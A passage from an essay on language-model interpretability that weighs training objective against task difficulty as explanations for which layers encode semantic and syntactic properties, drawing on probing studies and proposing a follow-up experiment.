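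The vectors changed most in the lower layers. In layers 1–8, the two kinds of training differed more than nine times as much as two masked models trained with different random seeds. Averaged over all layers, the difference was 56.5% between the two kinds of training and 49.7% between seeds, on a scale where 0% means identical structure, so the upper layers vary a great deal whatever the objective. The change also persisted after a return to masked prediction that lasted as long as the detour. When Touchent and de la Clergerie froze layers 1–8 during the detour, the benefit disappeared, but it remained when they froze layers 9–15.

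The study attributes the effect to the amount of training signal, because left-to-right prediction computes a loss at every position, while masked prediction does so at only a minority. The training objective can therefore change the layers that first take in the context, as well as those nearest the prediction. The study did not test word senses, so it is unclear whether the detour changes where a model represents them.

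### Are semantic tasks just harder?

The rival explanation is that a property that depends on several words and their relations takes more steps to compute, whereas a property that depends on one word can be read almost immediately. If semantic tasks tend to depend on several words and their relations, they will appear later in any network, whatever its training objective.

Tasks differ in how much context they need, even within syntax. For English, Pimentel and colleagues measured how many bits of uncertainty about a label remained after their probe used either fastText or multilingual BERT.

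| Task | Uncertainty at the start | After fastText | After BERT | Gain from context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 (4.4%) |
| Grammatical dependency | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 (12.2%) |

Context adds more than three times as many bits for dependencies as for parts of speech, and Tenney and colleagues also placed dependencies in later layers than parts of speech. Both tasks are syntactic, so a difference between syntax and meaning cannot explain their order. Kunz and Kuhlmann found the same effect within a single task, where accuracy peaked in later layers for words used as an unusual part of speech.

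Deeper layers can also hold more complex kinds of meaning. *I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results*, a LessWrong post, reports probes on Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. Properties of a single object, such as whether an apple is edible, were easiest to read in layers 2–7, and relations between two objects in layers 8–12.

The strongest support for a cause common to all objectives comes from *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026). They trained linear probes on five bidirectional and five left-to-right models to predict 58 properties of words, most of them measured through human ratings or reaction times. In both groups, properties such as word frequency peaked in earlier layers than properties such as pleasantness or concreteness. When each word's vector was averaged over 50 sentences, the order of the properties correlated at above 0.30 between every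 pair of models. Since both groups share this order, the difference in their objectives cannot explain it. However, as with Timkey and van Schijndel's averaged vectors, this tests a word's general meaning, not its meaning in one context.

In the same study, the best layer was in the last fifth of the stack for 29.7% of model-property combinations in the bidirectional models and 0.5% in the left-to-right ones. After Tikhomirova and Wulff subtracted the scores of probes trained on shuffled ratings, the figures were 7.4% and 0.9%. The direction of the difference is consistent with the training-objective explanation, but its size depends heavily on the correction, and the left-to-right models were also at least 24 times larger.

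Harder tasks do not always shift computation to later layers. Ben Artzy and Schwartz's mathematical model solved about 80% of sums with two numbers but only about 50% of sums with three. Yet for both, further processing of the earlier words was unnecessary from about layer 16 onwards.

Difficulty also cannot explain why accuracy falls again in later layers. A hard task may take Llama-2 eight layers and BERT-large twelve or twenty-two, perhaps because a larger model needs fewer steps. But if the sense of "bank" is easy to read at layer 8, the task's difficulty doesn't explain why it becomes harder to read at layer 20, whereas a change in what the model has to predict does. Difficulty therefore seems to better explain when a property first becomes readable, while the objective seems to better explain whether it stays readable near the top.

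Voita and colleagues' three models would allow a cleaner test than comparing BERT with Llama-2, because they share their size, training text and initial weights. One could run the Word-in-Context test at each layer of each model, scoring the pairs that people find easy separately from those they find hard. If difficulty determines the layer at which a word's sense becomes readable, accuracy on the hard pairs should rise at later layers in all three models. Accuracy should fall towards the top of the left-to-right model, and fall less or not at all in the other two, if the training objective determines what information later layers keep.
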